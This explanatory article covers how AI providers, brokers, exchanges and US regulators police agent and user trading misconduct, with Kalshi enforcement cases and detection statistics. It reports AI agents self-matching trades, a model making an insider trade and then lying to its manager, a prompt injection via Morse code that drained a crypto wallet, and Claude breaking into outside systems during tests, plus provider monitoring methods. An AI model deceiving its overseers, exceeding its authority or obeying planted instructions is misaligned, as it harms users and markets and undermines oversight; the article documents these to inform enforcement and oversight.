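# How AI companies police agents and users, and how regulators back them up or overrule them

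## What is layered enforcement, and who does what?

In layered enforcement, a company writes conduct rules for its own service, watches for breaches and removes offenders. A government agency acts as a backstop and can punish the offender, the company or both. US stock exchanges and brokers have worked this way since the 1930s. A looser version, based mostly on contracts, is now developing for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email, paying or placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction.

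A first-line enforcer is a private body that acts before any agency does. The regulatory backstop is the agency's power to act when private enforcement fails, is too weak or is itself improper. An AI agent usually has several first-line enforcers at once, each with a partial view. Following a single order is the easiest way to see who they are.

### One order, start to finish

Suppose a customer of Robinhood, a US retail broker that began accepting customers' agents in May 2026, wants to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives nearly the same instruction as a sample. The customer types the instruction into Cursor, a coding tool that can run agents on several companies' models, and chooses Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic is the model provider here, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. Cursor is the agent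 platform, a service that runs agents or lets them act on accounts.

Cursor sends the instruction to Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another company's service. Claude replies with a request to use one of the tools that Robinhood offers to agents. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that fetch quotes, simulate an order and return warnings, place the order, and cancel it. Robinhood receives the order, runs its own checks and sends it on. Many retail orders then go to wholesale trading firms, but in this example the order goes to an exchange, which matches it with a seller. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises both the broker and the exchange. If the agent had traded futures or other derivatives, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would supervise instead.

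| Layer | What it can see | Rule it applies | What it can do to an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Prompts, the model's replies, tool requests and the account data that tools return | Usage policy (contract) | Block a reply; warn, slow, suspend or ban the user |
| Agent platform (Cursor) | The user's instructions, settings and connected services | Terms of service (contract) | Disconnect a tool, close the account |
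| Broker (Robinhood) | The customer's identity, money, orders and trades at that broker | Customer agreement (contract), plus the SEC and industry rules that bind brokers | Reject an order, restrict or close the account |
| Exchange | Every order and trade on its own market, but no prompts | Rulebook | Fine, suspend or expel; refer the case to the agency |
| Government agency (SEC or CFTC) | Trading records across markets, and whatever it can compel the others to hand over | Statute | Impose penalties, take back profits, seek trading bans; act against the companies too |

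Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the contractual terms on what people may use its models for. It bans fraud, scams and breaches of any applicable law, and holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. Anthropic can warn a user, or slow, suspend or close their account, on suspicion alone. A companion page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, specifies that the bans cover illegal or fraudulent financial transactions and the use of multiple accounts to evade detection.

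Providers may see more of a customer's trading than one would guess. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees testing an in-house agent before its release, lists the data sent to Anthropic's systems: the accounts, buying power, positions, order history, simulated orders, and order placements and cancellations. Together with the prompts, this gives Anthropic both the trades and the stated reasons for them. But the agreement also forbids Anthropic to use the data for anything except providing the service to Robinhood, and that wording leaves it unclear how much policing Anthropic could do with the data. The in-house agent also makes Robinhood both broker and agent platform, so one company can occupy more than one row of the table.

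Brokers carry the heaviest legal duties of the private companies in this chain. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) stated that a broker with direct access to a market is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, including its customers' trading. The final rule, adopted that November, requires pre-trade checks (automatic tests that can reject an order before it reaches the market) and puts them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Brokers also carry out surveillance, which means inspecting activity after it happens for patterns that suggest abuse. A firm needs both kinds of control. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check that looks at orders one at a time may reject an order for 60 lots but let through six orders for 10 lots at the same price. Brokers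 can also use their contracts to restrict customers. The customer agreement that Robinhood had in force at the end of 2020 let it restrict a customer's trading "in its sole discretion and without prior notice".

Exchange rules have a firmer legal basis than Anthropic's usage policy, which the company can rewrite when it likes. Exchanges are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their industry under a government agency's supervision. The SEC, for example, supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for US securities brokers. The same conduct can violate both an exchange's rules and a statute. The law firm Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) compares two futures exchanges' bans on disruptive trading with the federal provision.

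The agency can impose much heavier sanctions than closing an account. In July 2013 the CFTC ordered Panther Energy Trading and its principal, Michael Coscia, to pay $2.8 million in penalties and surrendered profits, its first such order under a new federal ban on spoofing, according to Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*.

### Fraud, manipulation and trading abuse

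Fraud means getting money or some other advantage by deception. It can happen outside a market, as when a fake law firm bills people for work it never does. Manipulation means distorting a price, or other traders' picture of supply and demand. Trading abuse is the broad term for conduct that breaks market rules, including manipulation and some conduct that may deceive nobody.

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to sell shares posts large buy orders, waits for the apparent demand to raise the price, sells, and then cancels the buy orders. A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller, as when an agent's new buy order meets a sell order the agent placed a minute earlier. Insider trading is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, as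 when an employee learns at work of a coming merger and has an agent buy the target's shares before the announcement.

Whether trading conduct is illegal often depends on intent. The derivatives statute, which the CFTC (2013) quoted in its guidance, defines spoofing as making a bid or an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, so canceling is an offence only if the trader meant to do it from the start. The CFTC's reading, as Mondaq reports it, requires "some degree of intent" to cancel but no further aim of manipulating the price. A self-match triggers a surveillance alert whether or not anyone intended it, but deliberately arranging one to fake activity is wash trading, which is illegal.

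Software that places its own orders fits this scheme badly. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, argues that when an autonomous agent posts and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is unclear who, if anyone, holds the intent that the law requires. Robinhood's agreement with its employee testers makes them fully responsible for any spoofing or wash trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. The agreement settles responsibility between the tester and Robinhood, but it does not bind a court or the CFTC.

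### A bad user, a faulty agent or a hijacker

The simplest case is a user who deliberately uses AI to do wrong. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in February 2026 that it had banned accounts whose owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Those people used a chatbot alongside other tools, but a user can direct an agent to the same ends. Model providers are well placed to police such users, because the prompts often reveal the purpose and the model sometimes refuses. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise spoofing schedules that would evade surveillance in a simulated market, it refused in all 240 rounds. They tested only one wording of the prompt, and a determined user would certainly try others.

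An agent can also break a rule while pursuing a lawful task. In the same simulator, Nandi and colleagues had Sonnet 5.5 work as a market maker, which means continuously offering both to buy and to sell. The model made new decisions every minute for twelve minutes. Without pre-trade checks, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to the prompt reduced that to 2 of 30. Checks that reject any order about to hit the account's own quote reduced it to zero, though the full set of checks also reduced the model's two-sided trading by about 15%. A smaller model, Haiku 5.5, traded with itself in only 3 of 240 unchecked sessions, so the rate varies a lot between models. Sonnet 5.5 broke this conduct rule even though it refused every request to design a spoofing scheme. A filter looking for malicious prompts would have found nothing to flag in the market-making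 sessions.

Self-matches are a mild example. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) cites a worse one, a simulation in which a trading program trained only to maximize profit discovered spoofing and used it when it could place and cancel orders. That program learned by trial and error and was not a language model, so the result shows more about what a profit target can produce than about what today's commercial agents do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a language model made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trades close to zero but did not eliminate them. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" and reminds brokers that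 existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

Outsiders can also take over someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read and act on. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a case from May 2026. An attacker posted a message in Morse code on X, and two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, responded by transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a crypto wallet.

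These cases call for different responses. A ban suits the scammer, but it does little about a flaw in a model that thousands of other customers also use, and it punishes the victim of a hijacking. Yet any of them could produce a burst of large orders and quick cancellations that looks the same to an exchange. Ren and colleagues point out that the official record of orders still shows what an agent ordered, but no longer shows why. The provider and the platform hold the best evidence of the reason, in prompts and tool logs, while the exchange holds the best evidence of harm to the market.

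### Why private companies go first

Governments rely on private enforcers largely because those companies already hold the data, can act immediately and know how their own systems work. When the SEC proposed its rule for brokers in 2010, it cited the increased speed and automation of trading. A broker's pre-trade check stops an order before it can trade, whereas the CFTC's order against Coscia came in 2013, for trading in 2011. Technical knowledge probably matters even more with AI models, because the provider can change how the model behaves and no agency can do that directly.

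One of the arrangement's three standing weaknesses is that providers, platforms and brokers earn money from the users they would have to ban, while the losses from misconduct fall mostly on other people. Some legislators have noticed this problem. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman on brokers' responsibilities and on "the accountability of AI developers".

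Fair process is also a concern. A company can cut off a user on suspicion, and the user may never learn why. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess if they appeal, but it promises to reverse the sanction if the appeal succeeds.

The last difficulty is that there are gaps between layers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that abuse seldom stays on one platform and that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages, so each provider sees only part of it. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) examines the related problem of how a verdict on a single request relates to a sequence of messages and trades among several agents. Ren and colleagues conclude that no single firm's records can reveal whether agents are colluding or manipulating prices together.

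Rules can also differ from one company to the next. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, dated July 2025, OpenAI tells users not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions", while Robinhood publishes instructions for connecting ChatGPT to a trading account. OpenAI's page covers only ChatGPT agent, so a customer who follows Robinhood's instructions may not be breaking any rule. But the customer would have to compare both companies' documents to find out, and might still not be sure.

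## How do exchanges enforce their rules under a government agency?

Anthropic can largely decide how strictly to enforce its usage policy. Federal law requires a US exchange to enforce its own rules and sets out much of the procedure. An agency can then review the outcome.

Kalshi, a prediction market, is a useful example because its recent cases involve individual customers and simple facts. Its customers trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A "Yes" contract priced at 75 cents therefore implies about a 75% chance of the event, and the matching "No" costs about 25 cents. Kalshi is licensed by the CFTC as a designated contract market, as the big futures exchanges are. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* explains that all such exchanges are SROs with an independent duty to bring cases against misbehaving participants. The duty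 is old, but no exchange had acted on it over alleged manipulation of an event contract until Kalshi announced two cases on February 25, 2026.

### From rulebook to sanction

The CFTC's regulations require an exchange to obtain each trader's consent to its jurisdiction before granting access. Anyone who opens a Kalshi account therefore agrees that Kalshi may investigate and fine them. In the stock market, by contrast, FINRA and the exchanges can discipline brokers and the people who work for them, but not the brokers' customers. If a retail investor's AI agent spoofed a stock, FINRA could investigate the broker's supervision and refer the investor to the SEC, but it could not fine the investor.

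The CFTC requires exchanges to monitor trading during trading hours and to have an automated system that loads each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day and can detect suspicious patterns. An alert alone doesn't prove a violation, so staff have to investigate. On a futures exchange, they might compare the alert with the trader's other orders. On a prediction market, they also have to find out who the trader is and what that person knew or said. Kalshi's tools flagged a series of bets on President Trump's speeches because they were suspiciously well timed, according to Michigan Public's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026). The trader was a White House teleprompter operator who had gained about $90,000, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*.

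An exchange must open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to think someone broke a rule, or when CFTC staff ask for one. It normally has twelve months to finish. Kalshi opened more than 200 insider-trading investigations in a year, according to *CFTC and Lawmakers Address Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*. It has announced punishments in far fewer cases: two in February 2026, five on August 31, and others in between. Many alerts have innocent explanations, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean Kalshi is lax. Outsiders can't check how Kalshi closed the other investigations, although the CFTC can.

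Investigators then need answers, but a private body cannot issue a subpoena, so exchanges make refusing to answer an offense in itself. Kalshi's Rule 3.6(a) requires members to cooperate "promptly and fully" with any inquiry. FINRA, which has a similar rule for brokers and their staff, regularly bars people from the industry for ignoring its requests. US courts have generally held that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not apply to such requests, because the questioner is a private body. A trader who is also under criminal investigation may therefore have to choose between making statements that prosecutors could use and losing access to the market.

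If the evidence is strong enough, the exchange sends the trader a notice of charges. The trader may hire a lawyer, deny the charges and have a hearing before a disciplinary panel. The exchange's compliance staff may not sit on the panel. Many cases settle before a hearing. An exchange may also suspend someone before a hearing if it reasonably believes the market needs immediate protection.

The CFTC's regulations require sanctions to fit the violation and be enough to deter others. An exchange can issue a warning letter, but only one to the same person for the same violation in any twelve months. It can also fine, suspend or expel the violator. If customers have demonstrably lost money, the sanction must include full restitution, unless the exchange cannot reasonably determine how much is owed or to whom.

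Collecting a fine may be harder than imposing it. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for unpaid disciplinary fines. A broker who wants to stay in the business will pay anyway, but someone who has permanently lost access has less reason to. It is unclear whether a court would treat a prediction market's claim against a former customer the same way.

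A broker sanctioned by a FINRA hearing panel can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Some brokers argue that the Constitution doesn't allow FINRA to hold such powers. A trader on a futures exchange or prediction market can appeal internally if the rulebook allows it, and can then ask the CFTC to review the decision.

### What the SEC and the CFTC can do to an exchange

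The SEC's powers come mainly from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A stock exchange or FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. Some routine changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. It can also add to, delete or amend an exchange's or FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

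Anyone disciplined by an SRO has 30 days to apply to the SEC for review. The SEC then examines the record for itself and can cancel or reduce a sanction it finds excessive or oppressive, but it cannot use this review to increase one. If an SRO has been too lenient, the SEC has to bring its own case against the offender or take action against the SRO.

Section 19 also requires a self-regulatory organization (SRO), such as an exchange, to enforce its members' compliance with the securities laws and its own rules unless it has a reasonable justification for failing to. If it fails without one, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. The SEC can also remove responsible officers and directors. Revoking a major exchange's registration would harm the people who trade there, so in practice the SEC uses censures, fines and orders to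 reform.

The CFTC exercises less control over exchanges' rules and contracts before they take effect. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange must comply with core principles. For example, it must be able to detect rule violations and prevent manipulation, and it may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Within those principles, it writes its own rules. It can usually put a new rule or contract into effect by self-certification, which means filing a statement that it complies with the law. A new contract can start trading the next business day without the CFTC's approval.

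The CFTC also reviews discipline more loosely. It may affirm, modify or set aside an exchange's sanction, or send the case back, but it chooses whether to take the case. If an exchange does not enforce its rules, the CFTC can fine it, suspend its license for up to six months or revoke the license.

The CFTC also inspects exchanges when there has been no scandal. In a rule enforcement review, its staff choose a past period, typically a year, and go through the exchange's alerts, investigation files and disciplinary cases. They check whether investigators closed cases too early or took too long, whether the exchange had enough staff and whether the penalties were adequate. The CFTC normally publishes its report, with recommendations that it expects the exchange to follow. If an exchange quietly drops an awkward case, CFTC staff may therefore find it later.

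### George Santos bets on himself

In February 2026 Kalshi listed a market on who would attend that month's State of the Union address. George Santos, the former New York congressman whom the House expelled in 2023, traded the contract on his own attendance.

*CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reconstructs the trades from the CFTC's order. From February 12 to February 22, Santos bought "Yes" contracts, which were bets that he would attend the speech. Early on the 22nd he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a sober suit to it or "a bedazzled one". The "Yes" price rose sharply within hours, and he sold his whole position at a profit. On the 23rd he posted that his trip had become a nightmare, and the "Yes" price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price recovered. About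 40 minutes after the video he began buying "No" contracts, which the video had made cheaper. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching it on an airport television. The "No" price jumped, and he again sold at a profit.

Kalshi identified the trades, investigated them and referred them to the CFTC, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes an anonymous source as saying that Kalshi also referred Santos to the Justice Department. On July 31 the CFTC announced a settlement. Akin notes that this was the agency's first manipulation case in a prediction market. Kalshi's own sanction took effect four weeks after the announcement.

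| | CFTC | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied | Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act; CFTC Rule 180.1(a)(1) and (3) | Kalshi Rules 3.6(a), 5.17(n), 5.17(y), 5.17(z), 5.17(cc)(a) and 5.17(cc)(c) |
| Conduct they forbid | Fraud and manipulation, whether intentional or reckless | Fraud and manipulation; trading on inside information; trading on an event one can influence; failing to cooperate |
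| Trading period | February 12 to 25 | February 2 to 25 |
| Gain | $17,569.98 | $17,839.57 |
| Money | Repay the gain, plus a $17,500 penalty | $71,356 penalty |
| Ban | Three years, on all CFTC-regulated markets | Permanent, on Kalshi only |

*CFTC orders former Congressman George Santos to pay $35,000* (Knab, 2026) gives the CFTC's exact figures, and Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) gives the exchange's. They differ by $269.59 on the gain and by ten days on when the trading began. The longer period may account for the larger gain, but neither body has explained the difference.

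The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026) reports that the CFTC found Santos acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly". Santos neither admitted nor denied this. His lawyer said he had booked flights and a hotel, winter storms kept disrupting the trip, and he bought "No" only when he realized he could not get there safely. That would explain why he changed his position, but it is harder to reconcile with a video posted 40 minutes earlier in which he insisted he was going. Because the case settled, no court tested either account.

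According to Kalshi's notice, its Compliance Department "established reasonable cause to believe" that Santos broke the rules, which is a modest standard of proof. The same department set the penalty. The notice is titled a settlement, but Santos called the ban "frivolous nonsense", as Neumeister (2026) reports in *'I bet on myself. Literally'*.

Whether Santos cooperated seems to have mattered a good deal. The CFTC credited him with cooperating in its order, but Kalshi lists a breach of its duty to cooperate among his violations, without specifying in its findings what he refused to do. A Kalshi spokesperson told Neumeister that this was the exchange's first permanent ban, and that the people in the four other cases announced that day received temporary bans because they had cooperated. Santos may have been reticent because, as NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With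 the CFTC* reports, he was facing a Justice Department investigation over the same bets.

Kalshi's $71,356 penalty looks deliberately sized, since it is exactly four times Santos's gain in whole dollars. Under the CFTC's order alone, a trader who is caught gives back the gain and loses about the same amount again. By a rough calculation, the scheme would still make money on average if the chance of getting caught were below one in two. With Kalshi's penalty added, the trader gives back the gain and loses about five times that amount, so the scheme makes money on average only if the chance of getting caught is below about one in six. This calculation leaves out the bans, the publicity and the possibility that Santos never pays Kalshi, but even so, most of the financial deterrent in this case came from Kalshi rather than the CFTC.

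As far as the published terms show, the people who traded against Santos got nothing from either sanction. The CFTC's exception for restitution that an exchange cannot reasonably calculate may well apply, since it would be difficult to work out who bought because of his posts and who would have traded anyway.

Kalshi was the first to detect the conduct but the last to announce a punishment, six months after the trades. In first-line enforcement, the company is usually expected to act quickly and the agency to follow, but exchanges often hold back during a federal investigation, which may explain the delay. Kalshi's permanent ban complements the CFTC's, which covers every market the agency regulates but ends after three years. Santos will then be free to try Kalshi's competitors, though one of them, Polymarket, had already cut ties with him in June, as Neumeister reports.

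### Why an exchange may forbid more than the law does

The CFTC did not charge Santos with insider trading, although news reports often described the case that way. Akin explains that it probably could not have, because the offense requires a breach of duty to the source of the information, and Santos's travel plans were his own. The CFTC had to show deception instead. An employee of his who learned that he was staying home and bought "No" contracts could have faced an insider-trading charge.

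This limit is built into CFTC Rule 180.1. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule creates no general duty to disclose important non-public information before trading. Futures markets exist partly so that businesses can protect themselves using what they know about their own affairs, so a ban on trading with an informational advantage would defeat much of the markets' purpose. For example, a grain company that plans to buy a large quantity of wheat may lawfully buy wheat futures first, even though other traders don't know about its plans.

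A prediction market has less need to protect that kind of trading, because few people have a business reason to hedge against their own attendance at a speech. Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) accordingly bars anyone who has any influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The exchange has to show who the trader was and that the person traded, but it doesn't have to show a lie, a breach of duty or an effect on the price. If Santos had bought a single "Yes" contract, said nothing and attended the speech, he would have broken Kalshi's rule but, on Akin's reading, probably not federal law.

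Kalshi may set a stricter rule because traders agree to be bound by its rulebook, and because the CFTC's core principles set a minimum for exchanges without stopping them from going further. A stricter rule is also easier to enforce. An exchange can prove that a candidate bet on their own election with an account record, but it has to infer what someone intended from evidence such as messages and timing.

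The difference matters for AI agents because it is unclear who holds the required intent when software decides on the orders. Rule 5.17(z) covers trading done "directly or indirectly", so it would almost certainly have applied to Santos even if an agent had placed the bets. Rule 5.17(n) also makes it somewhat harder to escape liability by using an agent, since it covers conduct that is intended to manipulate the market "or has the effect of" doing so. But that rule also refers to sections of the federal statute under which the trader's state of mind matters, and it is uncertain how far it covers conduct that has this effect without the intent.

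A broad rule can cover more trades than an exchange intends to ban. Read literally, Rule 5.17(z) bars every voter from trading on an election in which they vote. Kalshi sells election contracts to Americans, so it evidently does not read the rule that way, and its staff must decide how much influence over an outcome disqualifies a trader. Traders can also break such a rule without knowing it exists. Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, admitted betting less than $1,000 on her own campaign and called it "a dumb mistake", Neumeister reports. Ben Midgley, who briefly ran for governor of Maine, said he had no idea candidates could not bet on themselves.

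The penalties for this kind of bet have varied. In February 2026 Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years, according to Akin. In August it fined Buckhout $2,589 and banned her for three years. It also imposed a three-year ban on Stephen Cloobeck, another former candidate for governor of California, who had bought $10,000 worth of contracts. The August group had cooperated, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that explains the whole difference. FINRA reduces this problem by publishing guidelines that list the usual range of sanctions for common violations.

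### When the exchange is the offender

Kalshi deserves credit for catching Santos, but it also created the opportunity by listing a contract whose outcome one man controlled. Exchanges earn fees when people trade, so they have a reason to list such contracts. Disciplining the trader doesn't address the exchange's decision to list the contract, so the agency has to police the exchange as well.

The clearest example of a penalty for lax enforcement is the SEC's case against the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) in June 2013. The exchange was supposed to enforce a rule that requires short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, to deliver the shares on time. According to the SEC's order, CBOE moved this work to a different department in 2008 and afterwards took no action against any firm for breaking the rule. Its investigators had no formal training in the rule and did not know how to tell whether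 a seller had failed to deliver. When they received a complaint about a member firm in 2009, they opened an investigation, became confused about whether the rule applied and closed it.

In addition to its incompetence, CBOE helped the same firm draft its defense when the SEC began its own investigation. CBOE edited the document that the firm sent to the SEC, and some of its edits made the document misleading. The SEC censured CBOE, ordered it to reform and fined it $6 million. This was the SEC's first financial penalty against an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight; its earlier fines against exchanges concerned the business side of their operations. The penalty came almost eighty years after Congress gave the SEC authority over exchanges. The SEC could punish a lax SRO, but for most of that time an exchange could reasonably have expected to avoid a fine.

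The CFTC (2024) also fined NASDAQ Futures, which had run a market in energy futures, in August 2024. The exchange agreed to pay $22 million for failing to properly disclose to the agency a program that paid certain traders to trade there. The case concerned honesty toward the regulator more than discipline of traders, but the two are connected because an agency that lets exchanges certify their own rules and contracts depends on accurate filings.

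Kalshi's current trouble with the CFTC is of this second kind. *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the agency investigated dozens of products Kalshi had allegedly offered without notifying it, and warned the exchange in November 2026 that charges were likely. *CFTC Examines Whether Kalshi Properly Notified It of Proposed Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the CFTC had flagged weather-related submissions. Kalshi called the matter a "procedural error" over a handful of contracts, many of which had never gone live, and said it was already fixing the problem. As of November 11, the exact charges were not public. The reported allegations concern Kalshi's filings, not its discipline of traders.

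In July CFTC staff advised exchanges that self-certifying several event contracts together would not protect any one of them from separate review. Staff could recommend halting a listing or make the exchange withdraw an inadequate filing and resubmit it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. By August the CFTC was investigating "mention markets", in which people bet on whether somebody will say a particular word. One person with knowledge of the inquiry told Michigan Public that these markets were "potentially very easy to manipulate". In September the agency warned exchanges that contracts on what a person says, or on whether a person attends an event, carry a heightened risk of manipulation, and that exchanges must address this risk before listing them (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). The warning came about seven months after Santos's trades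 and addresses the cause more directly than either of the sanctions against him.

The agency does not always prevail over an exchange. In June 2023 the CFTC (2023) opened a review of contracts that Kalshi had self-certified on which party would control each chamber of Congress, and it prohibited them that September. Kalshi sued and won in federal court a year later, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. An exchange with enough money and a good legal argument can get its supervisor's decision overturned, but few customers could hope to do the same with an exchange's decision.

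The CFTC also relies on Kalshi's surveillance and has publicly credited it. In August 2026 the agency used Kalshi's evidence in its case against the teleprompter operator, Perez, who settled for $172,000. The CFTC thanked the exchange for its help and cut his civil penalty by about 40% because he gave a voluntary interview and accepted responsibility, according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026). Earlier that month, after New York took legal action against Kalshi, the CFTC ordered the exchange to keep operating there, Mamudi (2026) reports in *CFTC orders Kalshi to continue operating in New York*. The agency also warned Kalshi of charges within about three months of both actions.

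## How do AI companies detect fraud and manipulation by agents and users?

Kalshi's surveillance staff work from a uniform record of who placed each order, when and at what price. A model provider works mostly from text, in any language and on any subject, and may know little about a customer beyond an email address and a payment card. The text sometimes reveals a user's plans, but more often it is ambiguous. For example, a scammer's request to translate a romantic message looks much like anyone else's.

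### From a prompt to an investigation

Automatic classifiers do the first round of checking. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as likely fraud and ordinary use. Providers run them on users' prompts, on the model's replies or on both. If the classifier's score is high enough, the provider can block the reply immediately, while a lower score may only add to the evidence against the account.

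Fraud is harder to recognize automatically than some other kinds of abuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known material. Fingerprinting known scam messages would help little, because a scammer can have the model write a new message for every victim.

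Refusals don't catch all abuse either. OpenAI found in October 2025 that its models refused plainly malicious requests, but that a meaningful share of the abuse involved requests that could have been innocent, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. It therefore looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

A provider has to connect many conversations to find a pattern. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization to do this when it began letting Claude operate computers. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries, and a reviewer can read the result. For example, a summary of ten thousand requests to click on advertisements reveals a click farm, even though each request is harmless by itself.

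Providers also check how a customer paid for an account, when and from where they signed up, and whether other accounts share those details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which investigators traced an account's logins to network connections shared with a group of banned accounts. The apparent user turned out to be a reseller passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Account signals work in every language, and providers can use them without reading conversations. These signals can link an account to known offenders but don't show what its owner is using it for.

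Human investigators handle few cases. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it wrote a summary of each. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons, or about 63,000 a day, too many for people to have investigated more than a tiny fraction.

Investigators can check facts outside the chat, which a classifier that reads only prompts cannot do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money for scam victims. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms held state bar licenses, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist.

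Investigators also get leads from other companies, and occasionally from messages that scammers happen to send them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes how a group, probably in Cambodia, sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to join WhatsApp groups, where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. The text message let OpenAI see the fraud as a victim would, which a provider can rarely do from its own records.

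### Why most alerts are false

When offenders are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to fraudsters, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 fraudsters and 49,950 of the 9,990,000 innocent customers. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than five innocent customers for each fraudster.

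| Invented example | Fraudsters | Innocent customers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| Also flagged by a second check | 8,100 | about 500 | 94% |

Human review is one remedy. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing all 58,950 flags would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A provider could do that once, but if it ran the detector every week and got as many new flags each time, it would need nearly 250 reviewers.

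The other remedy is to check each flag against a second signal. The table's last row shows the result if this check confirms 90% of the flagged fraudsters and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged innocents. Nearly all of the remaining flags are then correct, but the check misses another 900 fraudsters, bringing the total missed to 1,900.

That improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine submits the same words as the scammer who wrote it, so two classifiers that react to those words would both flag an innocent person. A suspicious payment or a tip from WhatsApp is usually more useful than a second reading of the same text.

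Anthropic searched its own records in two stages in 2026, after Claude had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then looked more closely at the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

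An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, but its method for selecting them overlooked some, and even a careful later review cannot catch transcripts that were never selected. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

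### A dating agency, a scam compound and an app studio

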